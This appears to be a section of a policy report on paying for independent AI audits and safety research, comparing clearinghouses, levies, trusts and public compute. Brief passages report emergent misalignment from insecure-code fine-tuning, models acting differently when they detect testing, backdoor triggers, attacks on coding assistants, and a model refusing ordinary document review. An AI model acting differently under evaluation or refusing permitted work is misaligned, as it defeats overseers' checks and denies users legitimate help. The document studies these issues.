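Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government set up a clearinghouse to stop developers from choosing their own auditors (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign one whenever a developer needed an audit. It would also collect fees from developers that opt in and use the money to support the auditing industry, including new firms.

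The clearinghouse would copy the neutral assignment and third-party payment used in the Gujarat reform. Its weakness is that membership would be voluntary. A company that expected a bad report could stay out, and one that received a bad report might leave. Because the clearinghouse would need developers' fees, it would have a reason to keep them happy. Congress could reduce this problem by making developers commit for several years, or solve it by making membership compulsory.

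Political influence is another concern. The Federation of American Scientists proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But the clearinghouse that assigns those auditors would also be a federal body, and a president who wanted to protect a favoured company or punish a critic might pressure its staff.

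Neutral assignment by a clearinghouse would remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer in return for another contract. But the developer would still run the model, and the auditor would need the developer to provide the right version and enough access to test it. The developer could still make the work slow or uninformative.

### Kalkar and colleagues' fund administrator

Under the compulsory levy that Kalkar and colleagues propose, a developer couldn't avoid examination by staying out. Once the fund administrator had collected the money, an evaluation would go through these steps:

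1. Approved evaluators bid for the work by submitting plans that set out their methods and the access they need.
2. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, rejects bids that fall short on expertise, staffing or security. It compares costs only among those that remain.
3. If several evaluators qualify, the committee chooses by rotation or open competition.
4. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
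5. The administrator pays the evaluator at agreed stages, such as when it finishes collecting data and when it submits the final report.

The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would find it hard to reward evaluators for favorable ones. Evaluators also couldn't earn more by finding more failures. That rule would still allow a bonus like the one in Gujarat, where auditors earned more when their readings matched the back-checks, whether those readings were high or low.

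The plan has its own version of back-checks. It would set aside a protected reserve within the fund for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The body that approves evaluators would also review some of their work at random. Suppose the fund has the $162 million a year estimated earlier for a levy on AI capital spending, and each deep-access project costs $1 million. If it repeats 20% of projects at full cost, it can pay for 135 new projects and 27 repeats, instead of 162 new ones. That reduction seems reasonable, given how much the Gujarat reform probably owed to its checks.

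An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access, and its decisions would be binding. A developer that refused a request would have to suggest an alternative. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding information.

This is the strongest protection in any of these designs, but it takes time. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, so a developer that lost a six-week dispute might have little reason to care what the evaluator found. The law could set a deadline of a few days for urgent cases and prohibit a developer from retiring the model during a dispute.

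Hardly any of these bodies exist yet. The administrator would sit under the organisation that approves evaluators, so companies that gained influence over that organisation could affect who was eligible for the fund's money without choosing an evaluator themselves.

### The Health Effects Institute's two committees

The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation founded in 1980, has worked on a similar principle for decades. It studies the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its Research Committee selects and oversees the studies. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, assesses the results.

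The separation makes the committees less likely to defend their own choices. A researcher who wants another grant has to satisfy the Research Committee, but its members don't write the public judgement on her finished work. The funders control neither committee, so they can't easily suppress an unwelcome result.

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s, after two large studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. Industry groups challenged the studies when the government used them to justify stricter limits. The institute hired a new team to reanalyse the data. Carmakers helped to fund the work, many of whom would have preferred to see the findings overturned. One of the original studies had found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted. The new team confirmed the finding and put the figure at 28%.

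An AI institute could copy the committees, but it would find the research harder to do because only the developer can provide its model. Scientists can buy a car or measure a city's air without a manufacturer's permission. The institute that carmakers help fund also gets money from the environmental agency, so it has another source of income if carmakers object to its work. A second funder could help pay an AI institute's salaries, but couldn't give its researchers access to the model.

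### The Oversight Board's trust

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. It pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already contributed. The trust initially received $130 million over six years. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust's company, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and the company can't end one unless separate trustees agree.

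For AI research, a trust would mainly provide stability, because researchers would know they couldn't lose next year's salaries over one critical paper. The initial contribution averages about $22 million a year, enough to host 46 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. But the money eventually runs out. Meta has continued to add to the board's trust, most recently in 2026, but it could stop.

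Protected salaries also didn't give the board control over information. In October 2021 the board reported asking Meta, then called Facebook, 156 questions about its early cases. The company answered 130, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. It also failed to mention a special review system for prominent users when the board was deciding whether to uphold the suspension of Donald Trump's account. The board could criticise the company for this, but had no access of its own to Meta's systems.

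Besides money, a developer could give a trust for AI research prepaid GPU-hours on machines the developer doesn't run, or a copy of each retired model's weights with instructions on who can use them. The weights would also let researchers keep using old models. The trustees would need good security, and a developer would probably agree to hand over a model's weights only after the model had lost most of its commercial value.

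| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner or researcher | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Whether to take part; the model and machines |
| Fund administrator | Companies, by law | An allocation committee | The model and machines, subject to binding arbitration |
| AI version of the Health Effects Institute | Government and industry | A research committee | The model and machines |
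| AI version of the Oversight Board's trust | One company | Trustees or a board they appoint | Future contributions, and any model or machine outside the trust |

### Control over the machines and the model

None of these designs would by itself give researchers a machine that the developer can't monitor or a model that it can't change. Brundage and colleagues list problems that evaluators already face when they use a developer's service, which can spoil a study even if the developer doesn't intend them. Companies have updated models during evaluations, set very low limits on the number of requests, and substituted weaker or compressed versions when their systems were busy.

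Evaluators can detect some substitutions by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly and a compressed version answers 70%. With 100 questions on each occasion, the 10-point drop is about 1.6 times the standard error (the typical size of random variation) and could easily be chance. With 500 questions, it is about 3.7 times the standard error, which would almost never happen by chance. At the token count and price assumed earlier, each round of 500 questions costs $5.

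This method works only if the change affects the answers to those questions. A developer that recognised the questions could also send them to the original model and send everything else to a weaker one. Mixing new questions with old ones would make that harder. A stronger approach is to use the chips' signed software report, described earlier for public facilities. If the report also covered the weights, an evaluator could confirm that nobody had replaced them, even on the developer's premises.

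Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, which is roughly the best evaluators achieve today. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They conclude that the top two levels aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. A pooled fund can make evaluators less dependent on a developer's money, but for now they will still have to trust the developer about some of what they are testing.

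A developer that logs a researcher's prompts may learn which weakness she has found and fix it before she finishes her study. The fix could benefit the public but harm her study. The fund's rules could require the developer to hide query logs from its model and communications teams by storing them on a separate system that only security staff investigating a suspected theft can access.

### What nine auditing systems suggest

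Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by examining models themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine areas, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, accounting and large online platforms. Eight of the cases were American, and the one on platforms was European.

Researchers found that public bodies do more of the auditing when possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. For example, public bodies are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private firms do most of the auditing in accounting and radio equipment. Public bodies also tend to be more involved where a few companies dominate the market, partly because there are fewer audits to do.

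Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of advanced AI for critical risks. Private auditors could handle most checks of a company's governance and security, as well as standard black-box tests, under public supervision. An auditor chosen by the company has reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. An auditor appointed by a public body has more reason to do good work, although it may have conflicts of interest if it also sells consulting services.

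The comparison doesn't show that these arrangements work well, because Stein and colleagues say they recorded who does the auditing but didn't measure how effective it was. Some of their measures are also rough, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate public concern about each industry. Political history may explain many of the differences, and copying the aviation system wouldn't necessarily make AI audits more accurate.

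Stein and colleagues' estimate that a large country would need hundreds of public auditors is similarly uncertain. It is based partly on staff numbers in other industries, scaled to a generative AI industry worth $25 billion a year, but by April 2026 Anthropic's annual revenue rate alone was higher than that. They also surveyed 11 people with experience in the field, whose responses suggested that a thorough adversarial test of one model might take 10 to 100 people for a month. At $400,000 per person a year, that would cost between $333,000 and $3.3 million. They recommend paying for this work with both public money and industry fees, which would at least keep a public auditor from depending entirely on one source.

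### Why Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model

Brundage and colleagues consider several alternatives to having the audited company pay. Insurers could pay for audits, or regulators could run a pooled fund. The money could also come from an industry levy, from businesses that use AI in high-risk work, or from some combination of these. The paper recommends none of these options because there is too little evidence about how well they work, and it calls for more research.

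Insurers and regulators may deserve particular attention. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses money, so it has good reason to want accurate reports. But it cares mainly about losses its policies cover. It might pay for tests of whether a model gives customers harmful medical advice and ignore a catastrophe that its policies exclude or that would bankrupt it anyway. Insurers also compete for clients, so one that demanded unusually tough audits could lose business to a less demanding competitor.

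Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company directly hired its auditor. Evidence on alternatives is scarce because governments have rarely changed this arrangement, so researchers have had few chances to study them.

Waiting for perfect evidence, however, would leave auditee-pays in place, and there is more evidence against it than against any of the alternatives. A regulator could start with neutral assignment and random checks and measure the results. If the true rates of false reports matched Gujarat's (29% under the old system and 6% under the new one), about 39 independent evaluations under each system would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

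There are only a handful of frontier developers, and evaluations of the same developer aren't independent. A trial could randomise the evaluator for each model and type of test instead of for each company, but it would need more evaluations to make up for that lack of independence. It would also need trustworthy back-checks, since nobody can count false reports without knowing the right answers. The regulator would therefore have to secure repeat access to the same versions of the models before the trial began.

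## Which research gets done under each way of paying?

Before funding can lead researchers to soften their findings, it limits them to questions someone will pay them to answer, on models they can access, in the time their money lasts. Company credits and public computers mostly support short studies, and researchers who rely on them can examine the internals only of open-weight models. A developer-funded duty or a levy could pay for in-depth work on closed models if the law also secured access, but neither would necessarily pay for a long study of the people who use those models.

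No country has tried all these ways of paying in the same field. Predictions about a mandate are therefore inferences from programme rules, prices, surveys of researchers and one close parallel, Twitter's decision to charge for its data.

### How funding rules steer the choice of subject

NAIRR accepts only researchers at American institutions, and among those, the better-resourced ones get most of the benefit from shared computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Smaller institutions could also apply, but applications take staff and free hours. The NSF funded 26% of proposals in fiscal 2024 and 19% in 2025, so the average researcher now needs about five attempts per grant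 instead of four.

Allen and Taufer worry that academics who need grants for promotion will study what they can get funded rather than what they consider most important. They raise this as a concern for surveys to test and have not measured how often it happens.

Donors' influence on topics is easier to observe. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits through NAIRR, but only for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). The same credits could have covered the computing for 16 interpretability studies at the earlier estimate of $208,000 each. Anthropic's first NAIRR credits, unlike OpenAI's, excluded research on model safety, as Harrington and Vermeulen noted in 2024. They also found that Anthropic and Inflection, another developer, brought in outside experts before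 a release mainly for risks the companies already prioritized, especially biosecurity. A researcher worried about a risk that no company prioritizes would probably struggle to get invited.

A model's safeguards can also make some subjects easier to research than others. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both let cybersecurity researchers apply for looser restrictions, but knew of no equivalent for people studying AI research and development. Another, who works on AI strategy, said that Anthropic's Fable model regularly refused to help review ordinary documents. These are a few people's experiences from mid-2026, but they suggest that two researchers with the same credits could get very different amounts of work done.

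NAIRR awards last 12 months, and the NAIRR Pilot's official instructions list "potential for near-term progress" among the criteria for choosing projects. Twelve months is long enough for most projects in the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a median project length of 123 days among the 229 lead authors it surveyed. The programme refers longer projects elsewhere, which would include a study that follows the same users for two years.

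One NAIRR rule especially affects research on closed models. According to the copy of the call on Granted AI, every company that donates resources has a representative on the committee that matches projects to those resources, and that person can read the reviews of proposals in the company's category. Applicants can keep their proposals from companies by asking only for government resources. But the government machines don't have closed models, so a researcher who wants to test a developer's product without warning the developer can't do it through NAIRR.

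### The compute gap between universities and companies

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Hao and colleagues collected 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among those that reported how many GPUs were used, the median was also four.

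The second figure has some weaknesses. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, and 46% of the surveyed authors whose papers gave a number had used more, often for experiments they left out. The sample also consists mainly of accepted papers, and it excludes projects dropped for lack of computing power because they never became papers.

Four H100s have 320 GB of memory in total. That is more than enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, which needs 140 GB, but far too little for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. Renting the 16 GPUs that the larger model needs would cost about $160,000 for a median project of 123 days. The 85% of researchers with no cloud budget are therefore largely limited to questions they can study on models that fit their existing hardware.

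Companies have no such limit. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that companies have more than 1,000 times as much compute as universities. In one week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. More recent budgets don't suggest that universities are catching up. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026, which is over 1,100 times the NSF's request for all kinds of AI in 2027, although the companies' total includes warehouses and much else besides AI.

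More computing doesn't automatically produce better research. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, although raw computing power correlated more strongly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. A clever experiment on a small model can be more valuable than a dull one that uses a large model. But citations measure what other academics find useful, not whether anyone outside a company has checked its most capable model. The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences states in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that safety research on the largest models happens mainly inside the leading labs.

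### Which models researchers choose

Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common choice in the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, followed by OpenAI's closed GPT models. The count covers every subject from translation to security and ends in 2024, so safety research today may look different. Still, it shows that researchers used closed models heavily when sending prompts was enough.

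For interpretability, outsiders rarely have a choice, because ordinary APIs don't return activations. Price would favour open-weight models even if they did. The interpretability study priced earlier involved three months of hosting and 200 sparse autoencoders, the small networks that break activations into features. The same study costs much less on a smaller model:

| Model | Hosting for three months | Autoencoders | Total |
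|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, 1 trillion parameters | $118,000 | $90,000 | $208,000 |
| Open-weight model, 70 billion parameters | $29,600 | $46,000 | $75,600 |
| Google's Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | $7,400 | Free | $7,400 |

The middle row assumes four H100s and activations about half as wide as the large model's, which halves the cost of each autoencoder. The last row is cheap because Google has published over 400 ready-made autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family. Their release probably drew many projects to Gemma 2 that might have used another model. A company can influence what outsiders study by giving them good tools for one of its models, without refusing anyone access to the rest.

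Researchers sometimes study the same question first in a closed model and then in cheap open-weight ones. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then started giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result they called emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tried. Within months Turner and colleagues reproduced it in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, which let them look for the cause in the models' activations. The original discovery depended on OpenAI selling fine-tuning to the public, which it can stop doing at any time.

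### What NAIRR projects are about

NAIRR's first call, in early 2024, gave first priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and second priority to health, the environment and education. The next call, from May 2024, was much broader. Interpretability, security and trust were part of one of six focus areas, alongside subjects such as laboratory automation and combining simulations with AI.

Even the first 35 projects were varied. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions research on the safety of language models, a model for aquatic sciences, and the identification of farm pests. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists over 600 requests and 350 approved projects by spring 2025. Agencies supplied resources to 266 projects and companies to 172, and some projects used both.

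The share of projects on AI safety, or on the models themselves, is surprisingly hard to establish. NSF published a two-year summary in 2026 that gives the number of teams and students but no breakdown by subject. It describes five projects:

- a model that recognises insects, weeds and plant diseases
- planning of radiation treatment for cervical cancer
- hidden attacks on AI coding assistants
- the National Deep Inference Fabric, for studying the internals of open-weight models
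- a test of whether AI can untie knots in a simulated rope

The last three examine AI models, and two bear directly on security or interpretability. Antypas listed three more projects, on removing hidden triggers from models, the reliability of compressed language models, and tracking wildfires with drones. Five of the eight are therefore about the models themselves. But the NSF picked these examples to show the programme at its best, and eight chosen cases can't reliably show what share of the 900 teams study models.

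As a rough cross-check, the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated from a random sample of NSF computing grants from 2018 to 2022 that 10–15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI, a category that included privacy and fairness. Interpretability received only about 2% of AI funding. If NAIRR followed the same pattern, 90 to 135 of its 900 teams would work on trustworthy AI and about 18 on interpretability. The true numbers could well be higher, given the first call's priorities and the field's growth since 2022.

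Demand probably affects which research gets done as much as the rules do. OpenMined's *Two Years In* reports that nearly all the proposals it receives as a NAIRR partner involve health data. OpenMined makes privacy software, so it would attract medical researchers anyway. Still, a general programme has to serve them, and the GPU-hours they use are unavailable to researchers studying deception. The NSF evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 proposed to examine the NAIRR pilot in one priority area, which could be trustworthy AI, human health or an environmental topic. If NSF chose health or the environment, the pilot's effect on AI safety research would remain unmeasured.

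A fund with a narrow purpose supports a very different set of projects. The UK's Alignment Project awarded £27 million in its first round to 60 projects, all on making AI systems safe and predictable (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). That is an average of £450,000 each. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so at least on this subject there are far more willing researchers than grants. The funded projects included work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, much of which can probably go ahead without any developer's permission.

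### What happened when Twitter started charging

Social media research provides the best natural experiment on price. From January 2021, Twitter let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access. The new plans charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts and $5,000 for a million. Anyone who wanted more needed an enterprise contract, which started at about $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. To keep collecting 10 million posts a month, a researcher would have needed the enterprise contract, at about $504,000 a year, slightly more than a year's hosting of the trillion-parameter model.

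That September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that campaigns for access to company data, surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of new data.

The survey probably overstates the damage, since people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. Price also wasn't the only cause. In July 2023 the company, by then renamed X, sued a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech there, and many respondents feared being sued too. Still, a hundred disrupted projects is a lot for 167 people over about seven months.

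The 27 projects that moved are the most relevant to AI. A researcher studying how rumours spread can often use another network, just as an interpretability researcher can use Llama, but someone studying whether X removes threats has to study X. Project size also mattered under the price list, since a small project could get by on the $100 plan but a large one became impossible. Charging for AI access "at cost" would have a similar effect if each group had to pay the full price of hosting.

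### Three projects under five ways of paying

Three projects show how the rules combine. The first, the interpretability study of lying in a closed model, needs salaries for about a year on top of its $208,000 cost.

The second is a replication. Suppose a developer announces that its model knowingly gives a false answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, and an outsider wants to repeat the test with new questions on the same version of the model. While the model is on sale, the queries cost about $15,000. Once the developer retires it, someone has to load it again, and a month on 16 H100s costs $39,500. There are many such statements to check. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It also reports that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a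 good replication would need prompts that look like ordinary use.

The third project follows chatbot users for two years to see whether heavy use makes people lonelier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about:

people in each group = 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a fairly small difference of 0.2 takes 400 people in each of two groups. If half of them drop out over the two years, the researcher has to recruit 1,600 in total. Paying each one $10 for each of nine surveys would cost at most $144,000, and employing two university researchers at $150,000 a year each would cost $600,000 over the two years. The total is at most $744,000, almost none of it for computing.

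All the entries in this table are inferences from the terms and prices of existing programmes and proposals.

| Way of paying | Interpretability study | Replication | Two-year study of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company credits | No, because credits buy only text | A small version, if the developer approves it and still sells the model | No, because credits can't pay staff or participants |
| Philanthropy | Yes, but on an open-weight model unless the developer agrees | Yes, while the model is on sale | Possible, with records that users volunteer |
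| Developer-funded duty | Yes, on the closed model, if the duty covers activations; salaries come from elsewhere | Yes, if the duty covers retired versions | Unlikely, because free use of a model isn't what the study needs |
| Levy | Yes, on the closed model if there is also an access duty; otherwise on an open-weight one | Yes, especially with money reserved for repeats | Yes, if the statute allows social research and long grants |
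| Public infrastructure | Yes, on an open-weight model | Only if a developer donates credits for that model | No, because it provides no cash and awards last a year |

The interpretability study gets done in almost every row, but often on a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study. This change is easy to miss because the paper still appears and the funder still counts it as research on deception in AI, even though nobody has looked inside the product that millions of people use.

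The replication costs less than either of the other projects but may be the hardest to fund. A developer has little reason to give credits to someone checking its own announcement. Grant and promotion committees looking for progress may see only a repeat of old work. The reserve for repeated evaluations in Kalkar and colleagues' plan could therefore change which research gets done, as well as catch errors. Under a developer-funded duty, the main obstacle would be timing. If the developer can retire a version after six months, a researcher who needs four months to win a grant and four more to do the work could lose access to the model before she finishes.

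The study of users has a different problem, because nearly every proposal defines access as access to a model, while this researcher needs records of what people did with it and for how long. In Anthropic's project with three outside groups, the groups received percentages for whole sets of conversations, which can't show whether the same person became lonelier over time. In the EU, the Digital Services Act might help when a chatbot is part of a very large platform. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a request under that law by two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, for Microsoft's data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. They also recommend collecting records directly from users who volunteer them.

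Volunteered records don't require the developer's permission, but they can't show what caused what. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a comparison of heavy and light users would find a difference in loneliness even if the chatbot did no harm. A better study would randomly give half the participants a feature that discourages very long conversations. Only the developer can turn such a feature on for some users and off for others, and keep it that way for two years. A law could in principle require this, but no current or proposed access law discussed here comes close. Companies would also reasonably object to outsiders setting a product's design for so long.

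### Could open-weight models make mandated access unnecessary?

If researchers already prefer open-weight models, a legislature might not need to mandate access to closed ones. Researchers can keep the same copy of an open-weight model for ten years, with no developer watching their queries or reviewing their papers. These are large advantages for research on how language models work in general. Findings from closed models can also be reproduced in tiny open ones, as happened with emergent misalignment.

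The best open-weight models are also only modestly less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average, and as of December 2026 the lag is still a matter of months. That delay hardly matters for a study of how models represent truth and falsehood.

The delay matters more for dangerous abilities, because the question there is what the newest model can do before many people have it. Developers' internal models are even further ahead. *Model access for third-parties* offers a guess that public models will trail them by three to six months. Added to Epoch AI's estimate, that would put open-weight models six to nine months behind the internal ones. The post also argues that a fixed delay means a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. In one scenario from the AI Futures Project, the best model in early 2029 speeds up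 software research by a factor of 84, and the best model from six months earlier by a factor of only 3.3. Those figures are speculative and concern AI used to do research, but the same reasoning would apply to a danger that first appears in the newest model.

The strongest open-weight models are also too large for most academics to run on their own machines. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, so hosting it takes 16 H100s, the same as the closed model in the earlier examples. A group with four GPUs will study a much smaller model. For most academics, then, the relevant gap is between the frontier and the models they can run themselves, and that gap is far wider than a few months. Public computing or a levy could close much of it without any access law.

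Some questions concern one particular product, and researchers can't answer them by studying a substitute, however capable. Testing Llama won't show whether the developer's statement about its own model's false answers is true. The loneliness study depends on the chatbot that people talk to, including its memory, its filters and the instructions the company adds to each conversation. Results vary even among open-weight models. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on text alone did much better on Google's Gemma than on Mistral's model.

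The objection therefore applies to much of the interpretability study but to hardly any of the other two projects. It is a good argument for keeping a mandate narrow. The mandate could require researchers who ask for activations from a closed model to explain first why an open-weight model wouldn't do, much as the Digital Services Act requires applicants to show that they need the data they request. That would reduce the number of expensive requests. But developers could also use the requirement as an excuse to refuse requests, so they shouldn't be the ones who decide.

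Another weakness of relying on open-weight models is that companies release them voluntarily. Llama became the most common model in academic papers because Meta chose to publish its weights. If the leading open-weight developers kept their next models closed, researchers would still have the old copies, but these would fall further behind the newest models with every release.
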